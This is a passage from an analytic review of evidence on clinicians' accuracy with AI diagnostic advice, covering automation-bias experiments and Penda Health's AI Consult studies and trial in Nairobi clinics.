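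Physicians who were offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole difference came from those three, physicians lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

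Trained doctors in the trial accepted many of ChatGPT's errors, even though they were free to ignore its advice. They did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the damage.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 25 multiple-choice cases from the American licensing examination to 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. One group received no explanations, one received correct explanations, and one received plausible but misleading explanations. The misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly improve it. Ong, Sui and colleagues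 (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that experts had verified the correct explanations, so poor quality doesn't explain the lack of benefit. They also note that students given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, and a confident student is less likely to ask for help.

With only about 37 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations. Khanna and colleagues did find one in a larger experiment, in which 257 Chinese medical students were asked to choose the right medicine in 15 written cases, each with five options. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw an explanation. GPT-4o was wrong on about 27% of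 the questions, without the researchers planting any errors.

An explanation raised the probability that students assigned to the correct answer from 87.4% to 93.7% when the model's advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Explanations helped by 3.3 points overall because the model was right far more often than wrong.

The wrong advice itself did more harm than the explanation, however. Students who had already picked the correct medicine before seeing wrong advice ended up giving it only 35.7% of the time on average when the advice had no explanation, and 21.3% when it had one.

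### How much experience protects

None of these experiments compared novices with experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest comparison, a radiology study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell too, by almost half, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The two groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so the gap with wrong ones is hard to explain except by the experienced radiologists' greater resistance to bad advice.

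The dermatology study is larger, and its participants vary much more in medical knowledge, but its result is less clear than the headlines suggest. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma. An image-reading program also gave an answer for each photograph, and it was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only that answer with a confidence level, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

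Overall, the program raised the laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

| What laypeople saw | Change when the program was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

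The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from hundreds of skin diseases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the program raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on them.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects against bad advice, and it may well. But a group that starts at 11.5% cannot drop much. The physicians also left much of the good advice unused. The program was right about four times in five, so a physician who always copied it would have scored far higher than the 33% they reached, although many did put the right disease second or third. Resisting bad advice is less impressive if the physicians also neglected good advice. Medical Economics describes a well-documented tendency, strongest in highly trained people such as physicians, to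 override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate.

To make a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the program more often than the physicians did. The study's measure of deference weakens this result, because it classed as deferential anyone who was right only when the program was right. A student who rejected both of the program's mistakes but named another wrong disease would still count as deferential. The measure also makes it unsurprising that the deferential participants did worst without help.

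In a Swedish study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 medical students, trainee general practitioners and general practitioners to judge whether each of 21 photographs showed a normal eardrum, an acute infection or fluid without acute infection. The participants then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities they believed came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

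| Experience | Accuracy when the advice was right: before and after | Accuracy when the advice was wrong: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Physicians, 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| Physicians, 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| Physicians, 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

The most experienced physicians lost 20 points when given wrong suggestions, the largest fall of the four groups. Hedman and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their claim that this group was not misled. But the group also had the most right answers to lose, and it lost about a third of them, while the students lost half of theirs.

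Another way to look for protection is to count how often people changed their minds. Across all groups, participants who had first given the right diagnosis dropped it in 174 of the 322 cases where the advice was wrong (54%). From the ratios that Hedman and colleagues give, the students dropped about 58% of their right answers and the most experienced physicians about 47%. In the opposite situation, where the advice was right and the participant had been wrong, the students came round about 48% of the time and the most experienced physicians about 60%. So the experienced physicians followed good advice somewhat more readily than bad, and the students did not. (The counts behind the second comparison don't quite match the accuracy in the table, so it is rougher than the first.)

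Wrong advice can even do more damage, in absolute terms, to clinicians who know more, because those who know little have few correct diagnoses for the model to overturn. In Khanna and colleagues' study, students who scored above average but were unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when an explanation accompanied wrong advice, the largest loss of any group. Students who scored below average but were confident gained most from explanations. The analysis was exploratory and all the participants were students, but the results fit the Swedish figures.

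It is uncertain where clinical officers would fall on this scale. They have less formal training than the physicians in these experiments, but after some years in a clinic they have seen far more malaria than a Swedish trainee has seen ear infections. A community health extension worker asked about an unfamiliar disease is probably closer to the students, or perhaps even to the laypeople. Field trials in Kenya and Nigeria are more direct evidence than any photograph study because they recorded what such workers did with live advice.

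### Harm from wrong advice and the net effect

Experiments designed to show the harm from wrong advice have to include a lot of it. Half the cases in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial contained an error, as did 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. In the Kenyan audit mentioned above, physicians judged about 8% of responses from Penda's earlier tool potentially harmful. These rates don't measure quite the same thing, but the planted errors were clearly more frequent than harmful advice was in those clinics.

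At more natural error rates, inexperienced users tend to benefit overall. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and the weakest students gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the rest did, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better.

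*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports a similar balance of benefit and harm for a program that reads children's X-rays. The program corrected an inexperienced hospital doctor's wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and made a correct one wrong in 1.5%.

A short calculation shows how the balance depends on the model. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *G* the gain in the clinician's accuracy when it is right, and *L* the loss when it is wrong. Then:

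Net change in accuracy = *aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*

The tool breaks even when *a* = *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*), which has the same form as the treatment threshold. The next table applies this formula to the Swedish groups and to the laypeople who read language-model explanations, with changes in percentage points.

| Group | *G* | *L* | Net change, model 95% right | Net change, 70% right | Net change, 40% right | Break-even accuracy |
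|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 14 | 18 | +12 | +4 | −5 | 56% |
| Physicians, 5 years or less | 17 | 16 | +15 | +7 | −3 | 48% |
| Physicians, 6–10 years | 16 | 15 | +14 | +7 | −3 | 48% |
| Physicians, 11 years or more | 16 | 20 | +14 | +5 | −6 | 56% |
| Laypeople, skin photographs | 13.4 | 21.1 | +12 | +3 | −7 | 61% |

With a model that is right 70% of the time, every group gains overall but loses heavily on the cases where the model is wrong. The least experienced physicians gain the most, as Hedman and colleagues found, but when the made-up advice was 86% accurate, they gained 12 points and the most experienced gained 11. Part of the gain in all four Swedish groups may have come from seeing the photographs a second time, since no group saw them again without advice.

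For clinics without tests, the important pattern in the table is that the least experienced physicians benefit by about 3.3 percentage points less for each ten-point fall in the model's accuracy. In the Turkish lung clinic described earlier, ChatGPT-5.2 had chest X-rays and agreed with specialists on 65% of patients. At that level, the least experienced group would still gain about 5 points. Without a test, nobody can be right about the man with the cough more than 40% of the time, and the table shows a loss for everyone at that level.

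That last figure is too pessimistic, because the table assumes that *G* and *L* stay the same as the model gets worse. Wrong advice does harm only if the clinician would otherwise have been right, and in the man's case she couldn't do better than 40% either. If she would have diagnosed tuberculosis anyway, getting the same diagnosis from the model does no harm. Clinicians might also trust a model less after finding it wrong a few times. But they have few chances to discover its errors in a clinic that rarely confirms diagnoses, so their trust may fall slowly or not at all.

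The table's second weakness is that it counts every diagnosis equally, which makes its results too optimistic. Missing meningitis does far more harm than correctly identifying a mild ear infection does good. If losing a correct diagnosis did five times as much harm as gaining one did good, the break-even accuracy for the least experienced physicians would rise from 48% to 82%. A model that is usually right about common illnesses could then do more harm than good if its errors were concentrated in the dangerous ones, which none of these experiments measured.

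Studies that use written cases and photographs may also exaggerate how easily people accept a model's errors, because the participants have no patient in front of them. Khanna and colleagues paid their students for accuracy and gave more to charity when they did well, but nobody's treatment depended on the answers. In live care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the classifier could miss a doctor accepting a single wrong suggestion.

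Most of the experiments used models that are now out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes, which moves clinicians' results towards the better end of the table. Khanna and colleagues expect each remaining mistake to be harder to spot, because better models write more persuasive explanations.

### Training, explanations and confidence ratings

There is little evidence that training clinicians to be sceptical helps them catch a model's errors. The Pakistani physicians had already had 20 hours of this training. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested an exercise meant to help physicians judge how far to trust an AI's list of possible diagnoses. The exercise did not improve their accuracy, and those who did it still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The exercise may have failed because physicians received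 no warning when they were trusting the AI too much.

Better explanations look no more promising. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

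Removing explanations would not necessarily help. In the dermatology study, a written explanation increased the laypeople's gain by 4.8 points when the program was right and their loss by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On those figures, explanations help on balance if the program is right more than about 58% of the time. The threshold for Khanna and colleagues' students is 44%. A clinic could reasonably keep explanations for questions the model answers well, such as guideline checks, and be more wary of them for diagnoses that depend on a missing test.

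A tool could instead show its uncertainty. Khanna and colleagues gave some students the model's top two answers with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another. Among students who saw explanations and wrong advice, those who also saw probabilities gave the correct answer more weight (11.6%) than those who did not (7.3%). When the model was right, they gave the correct answer slightly less weight. Probabilities therefore seem to have made students follow the model a little less in both situations, as one would expect if they took the uncertainty seriously. Khanna and colleagues report that showing probabilities backfired, because when the model was wrong, explanations did more harm with probabilities (6.6 points) than without them (3.1 points), but that comparison leaves out the starting points.

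*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests whether two prompts used together lead physicians to accept fewer wrong recommendations from a language model. It was planned for 50 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 from January 2026. One prompt gives physicians a baseline for the model's general accuracy, and the other adds a colour-coded confidence signal to its advice in each case. Because physicians receive both prompts, the trial would not show which one produced any benefit.

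The two prompts would also fail in different ways in a clinic without tests. A statement such as "this model is right 85% of the time" is true only of the test cases. If those cases included blood results and scans, the figure is too high for a rural clinic without them, and a clinician who anchors on it will trust the model too much.

The colour is useful only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In Khanna and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o's confidence barely did. It was above their cut-off in 52% of cases, and 74.4% of those answers were right, compared with 73.4% overall. Newer models' confidence generally matches their accuracy better. But as the experiments on missing information showed, some still answer confidently when half the message is gone, and one medical model was overconfident when the evidence was moderate and conflicting.

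A model also can't lower its rating for a missing finding when nothing in the note shows that it is missing. If the clinical officer never examines the feverish woman's neck, the note still looks complete, and the model may well rate a malaria diagnosis green. The officer then has a fluent explanation, a green rating and no test that could contradict either, so a misplaced rating could be worse than none.

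Even a perfectly accurate rating has limited use there. It would be red for the man with the cough, because tuberculosis is only 40% likely, and for every other man with the same notes. If many of a clinician's patients are like this, she will see so many red ratings that she may start to ignore them. It might be more useful for the tool to name an observation that would change its advice, such as a stiff neck or a previous episode of tuberculosis, because she could then check for it. None of these trials tested this approach.

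### Deciding before looking

As a remedy, researchers most often recommend that clinicians commit to their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order by having half of their participants answer before seeing the program's answer and the other half see the program's answer first. Seeing it first raised the share of physicians who counted as deferential by 19 percentage points when the advice came with a language-model explanation. Among laypeople, the average increase across the four formats was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

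Once all participants had seen both the photographs and the advice, neither laypeople nor physicians differed significantly in accuracy according to whether they had seen the advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for letting the human go first. The participants who saw the advice first also got a chance to reconsider with it hidden, which a busy clinic would not normally give them and which may have undone some of the effect of seeing it first.

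Other experiments suggest that making a diagnosis before seeing advice offers only modest protection against wrong advice, since writing down a diagnosis gives a clinician no new reason to keep it. Khanna and colleagues' students all gave probabilities before they saw any advice, but wrong advice still overturned most of their correct answers. The Swedish participants first diagnosed all 21 photographs unaided, yet gave up more than half of their correct answers when the advice disagreed.

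Recording a diagnosis before consulting the model is still worthwhile because it takes a minute and leaves a record. A supervisor who visits once a month can see where the model changed a health worker's mind and ask about those patients first. An AI reviewer built into the medical record, like Penda's, already follows this order because it works only after the clinician has entered something. With a chatbot, the order depends on the user. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the dermatology researchers favour a variant in which the clinician gives a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. For the man with the cough, the AI could suggest lung cancer without arguing against tuberculosis.

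Deciding first also depends on the clinician's own judgement, which regular use of a tool might weaken. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lost some of their proficiency after exposure to AI assistance. Students and new health workers may instead never learn to do the task without help, which Ong and colleagues call "never skilling". The evidence for this is thin. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites a Nigerian survey in which 44% of medical students said they had used AI during clinical training, but use alone doesn't show that their reasoning has suffered. Ong and colleagues also describe a 12-month study of 372 students in which those who used AI more, supervised by senior clinicians, later reported better AI literacy, which in turn was associated with better critical thinking. However, those students rated themselves,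 and the result may not carry over to a community health extension worker who uses a chatbot in her first job, because she may have neither a supervisor nor a test result to show when she or the chatbot was wrong.

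## What happened in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health's 16 urban clinics are open day and night and handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Their clinical officers have been getting a language model's advice about their own patients since February 2024, and researchers have published three large studies of the results. In most of the experiments described so far, no patient's treatment depended on the model's answers.

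### A button for a second opinion

Penda had worked for years to improve its care before it used a language model. It moved to electronic records in 2017, and in 2019 and 2020 it added reminders based on decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues, although Penda was doing other quality work at the same time. The reminders covered only some of the conditions clinicians saw, and gaps remained in their history-taking and diagnoses.

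In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians could press a button and choose a full review of the case, a one-paragraph summary, a treatment plan or, from September 2024, feedback on their notes. The software sent OpenAI's GPT-4o everything recorded for that visit, except details that identified the patient, and displayed the reply.

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, tracked 258,106 visits and interviewed staff. Over eight months, use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47%. The figure of about 60% given earlier describes the most enthusiastic clinics better than the network as a whole. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. They complained of poor internet connections, recommendations for medicines unavailable in Kenya, and a reply that wrongly identified Zefcolin, a local cough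 syrup, as an antibiotic.

Thirteen of the staff said the tool saved them time seeking second opinions from colleagues. A health worker alone in a rural post has no colleague to ask, so the advice might be more useful to her. But she also has nobody nearby to catch a mistake, such as not recognising that Zefcolin is a cough syrup.

### The audit of 1,469 records

The audit by Agweyu and colleagues, which documented findings the model invented, also shows what clinicians did with this first version's advice. Physicians compared the clinician's original notes, the model's reply and the final notes for each of 1,469 randomly chosen visits from July to September 2024. They found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes (37%), most often an inappropriate medicine. In 137 of these, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening.

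The reviewers judged 115 replies (7.8%) potentially harmful and rated 37 of those as major concerns. Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups must have used different standards.

Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 917 visits (62%). Their changes in other visits removed a risk completely in 67 and partly in 51, though the paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118 visits. Harmful recommendations also reached the final notes in 67 visits, in full in 25 and in part in 42.

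The tool therefore reduced a risk more often than it passed one on. However, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the helpful advice.

That comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers re-examined the advice rated as a major concern, they found that much of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then left her notes unchanged could be counted as having adopted harmful advice, even though she had only kept to her own plan. To adopt helpful advice, she usually had to change something. The model still failed these patients by missing errors the clinicians had already made.

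A larger problem was that clinicians often did not act on good advice. They kept a risky plan in 420 visits, and in 362 of those the model had offered helpful guidance. In one case where the clinician did respond, a child had a cough and abdominal pain, and the model pointed to long-standing soiling and suggested constipation as the cause. The clinician examined the child again and prescribed laxatives, a change of diet and a toilet routine, all of which a rural post could do without a laboratory.

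The audit also had no comparison group, and it covered only the full case review, which accounted for 15% of clinicians' requests in Obong’o and colleagues' data. Penda's quality team found no patient injured by the harmful advice, but it relied on follow-up records and incident reports, which could miss a patient who got worse at home.

### How the second version works

With the automatic version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, a visit runs as follows, according to Korom and colleagues:

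1. The clinician fills in five parts of the record: the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time she clicks away from one of them, the software sends GPT-4o what she has entered so far.
2. The software adds Penda's instructions. These describe the clinic and local diseases, summarise the relevant guidelines, state what to check at this stage, and give examples of entries that deserve each colour.
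3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. This takes less than three seconds on average.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for serious ones, opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.
5. She can change what she wrote, which triggers a new check, or leave it as it is.

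The timing took several attempts to get right. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

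No numerical cut-off separates yellow alerts from red ones. Penda tuned the alerts by rewording the instructions and changing the examples. It made missing vital signs a red alert, but it had to relax the rule on missing history because clinicians were getting too many pop-ups. Korom and colleagues accept that the missing questions were reasonable, but acting on every alert would have changed the clinics' practice too much. Early alerts also wrongly flagged missing blood pressure in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. A rural clinic would have to repeat this tuning for its own staff and equipment.

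In an example that OpenAI published, a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis but hadn't noted that the patient's blood count showed anaemia with unusually small red cells. The model's warning recommended looking for the cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The correction was possible only because the clinic had done a blood count, which many rural posts can't do. The published record shows no further test to confirm that iron deficiency was the cause.

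### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, though their tables add up to 39,579. (OpenAI's summary gives 20,859 visits with the tool and the tables give 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

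A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The results below cover the main period, which began on 1 March.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
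|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. Improvements of that size across a whole network would be valuable, but the reviewers still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with the tool.

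When two reviewers scored the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would normally make a difference between the groups harder to detect rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the tool also changed the notes that reviewers read. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. A fuller note can make a diagnosis look better supported even if the patient's care is the same, which could also help explain the gap between notes and examinations in the Nigerian study mentioned earlier.

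Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour of each check with the reviewers' verdict.

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were more likely when the alert was red. But even with a green tick, one diagnosis in five and one treatment plan in three contained an error. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether an error was likely. This is discouraging because the choice of test matters most in clinics where the clinician has to decide which patients should travel to get one.

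### Getting clinicians to use the alerts

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but chance could explain both differences. Clinicians who could see the tool's alerts left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as those who couldn't see them.

Penda then fixed delays in the software and began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers explained why the alerts mattered, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end.

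The share of visits in which an initial check triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes. Clinicians may also have been learning what to write to avoid a pop-up, and the alert counts can't distinguish between the two.

The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. A rural health worker with patients waiting would notice the difference. She would also have no managers or colleagues on site to coach her, so the first month's results may be a better guide to a rural post than the second month's.

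Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it (*p* = 0.23), but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients looked for care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who received medicines that reviewers thought inappropriate were less likely to look elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they expected.

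OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, whom OpenAI thanks for feedback, told Time that the field needs many more prospective studies of this kind. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* asked, in response to the same figures, "whether we are being honest about the distance still to travel".

### Two deaths and the alerts before them

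Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Two of these patients died.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician didn't have the tool. The software still ran in the background and produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but nobody could see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another assessment of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues can't tell whether the clinician saw them, because the infant died during the first month, when red alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

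Korom and colleagues write that correct use of AI Consult could potentially have prevented both deaths. They may be right, but the reviewers of the alerts already knew what had happened to the patients. In the group without the tool, about 40% of visits would have ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians would have seen the same colour for thousands of patients who were in no such danger. They could have recognised a patient who was in danger only by reading the text of the alert. The warnings may never have appeared to the infant's clinician, so it is also unfair to say that the clinician ignored them.

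The paper reports no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but in three cases the model failed to suggest a safer course. These involved a misdiagnosis related to a peptic ulcer in a child, a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy, and a missed positive test for a stomach infection. In three others, one of them with the tool, the notes had too little detail for the tool to help or the patient left early. Staff could report only the harm they heard about, so the 12 would not include undiscovered misdiagnoses. OpenAI's public summary mentions the reports but not the deaths.

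### The randomised trial

Neither study could show whether patients were better off. To find out, Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial from 22 April to 16 July 2025 in all 16 clinics. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the second version of AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They left out routine check-ups, anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, people whose mental state prevented them from consenting, and people who couldn't or wouldn't take follow-up calls.

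The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a late referral or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which clinicians had the tool.

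Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with odds between 45% lower and 8% higher.

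### How the adjustment reverses the result

A tool can reduce treatment failures in every clinic and still appear to increase them overall if the clinicians who have it see a larger share of their patients in clinics where treatment fails more often. Here is an invented example with two clinics.

| | Treatment failures with the tool | Treatment failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
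| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined figures suggest that it increases them. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare patients within the same clinic, which the trial's statistical model does in effect:

log odds of failure = *a* + *bT* + clinic effect + clinician effect

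*T* is 1 if the clinician had the tool and 0 otherwise. The clinic and clinician effects allow for higher failure rates at some clinics and among some clinicians, regardless of the tool. *b* measures the remaining difference between having the tool and not having it, and the adjusted odds ratio is *e*^*b*. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a *b* of −0.26.

The trial's patients were unevenly split between the two groups at some clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 with it and 585 without. Chance can easily produce such gaps when researchers randomise 103 clinicians instead of thousands of patients. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, that would explain the reversal. A few clinicians with many patients and many failures could have a similar effect. Agweyu and colleagues don't give failure rates by clinic, so readers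 can't check either explanation.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, and it comes from the trial's primary analysis. But the result needs caution because its direction depends on the method of analysis and the trial recorded only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The paper's estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model used to produce them pulls each clinic's figure towards the average for all 16.

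### Notes, antibiotics and diabetes

The notes improved again. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of three measures: the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

Antibiotic prescribing barely changed. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, compared with 79% for clinicians without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often antibiotics were used correctly. Patients in the group with the tool spent an adjusted average of 15 US cents less on antibiotics. This saving is larger than the 4 cents per patient that Penda paid for the model, but that figure excludes software, support and staff time. The University of Birmingham, several of whose researchers worked on the trial, attributes the saving to more cost-conscious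 prescribing, but in the paper the researchers are less sure of the reason.

The trial provides little evidence about malaria, a common concern in many rural clinics. Only 59 patients in the comparison received malaria medicine, and 13 of them got it after a negative test or without a test.

Clinicians with the tool classified 50% of adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the other group (adjusted odds ratio 0.88, 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool moved some patients from "at risk" to "already diabetic". The published counts give this little support, since 32 and 33 patients in the two groups were diagnosed with diabetes, while the at-risk counts differed by about 135. That difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons.

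Clinicians tested only 5.1% of the at-risk patients for diabetes in the group with the tool and 5.8% in the group without it. Penda's clinics can measure blood glucose cheaply on site, so a shortage of equipment is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates. If the tool did not lead clinicians to use a test they already had, supplying rural posts with more tests may not be enough to increase testing.

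### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, 92% in total. It rated another 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. They responded far more often than in the 2024 audit, when most advice changed nothing, although red alerts concern more serious problems than the first version's general reviews did. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians had followed the alert at least partly in at least 484 of the 716 cases where the panel faulted their decision, since they set aside only 232 alerts in total. The most likely explanation is that they often did some of what a good alert recommended but left out something important.

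At Penda, most of the serious warnings were sound, and the more common problem was that clinicians did too little about them. This is nearly the opposite of the experiments with planted errors, where people accepted too much bad advice. Clinicians may still have followed some of the 42 poor alerts, so automation bias remains a risk. But a clinic that trained its staff only to be sceptical could make the more common problem worse.

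### A small benefit, or too small a trial?

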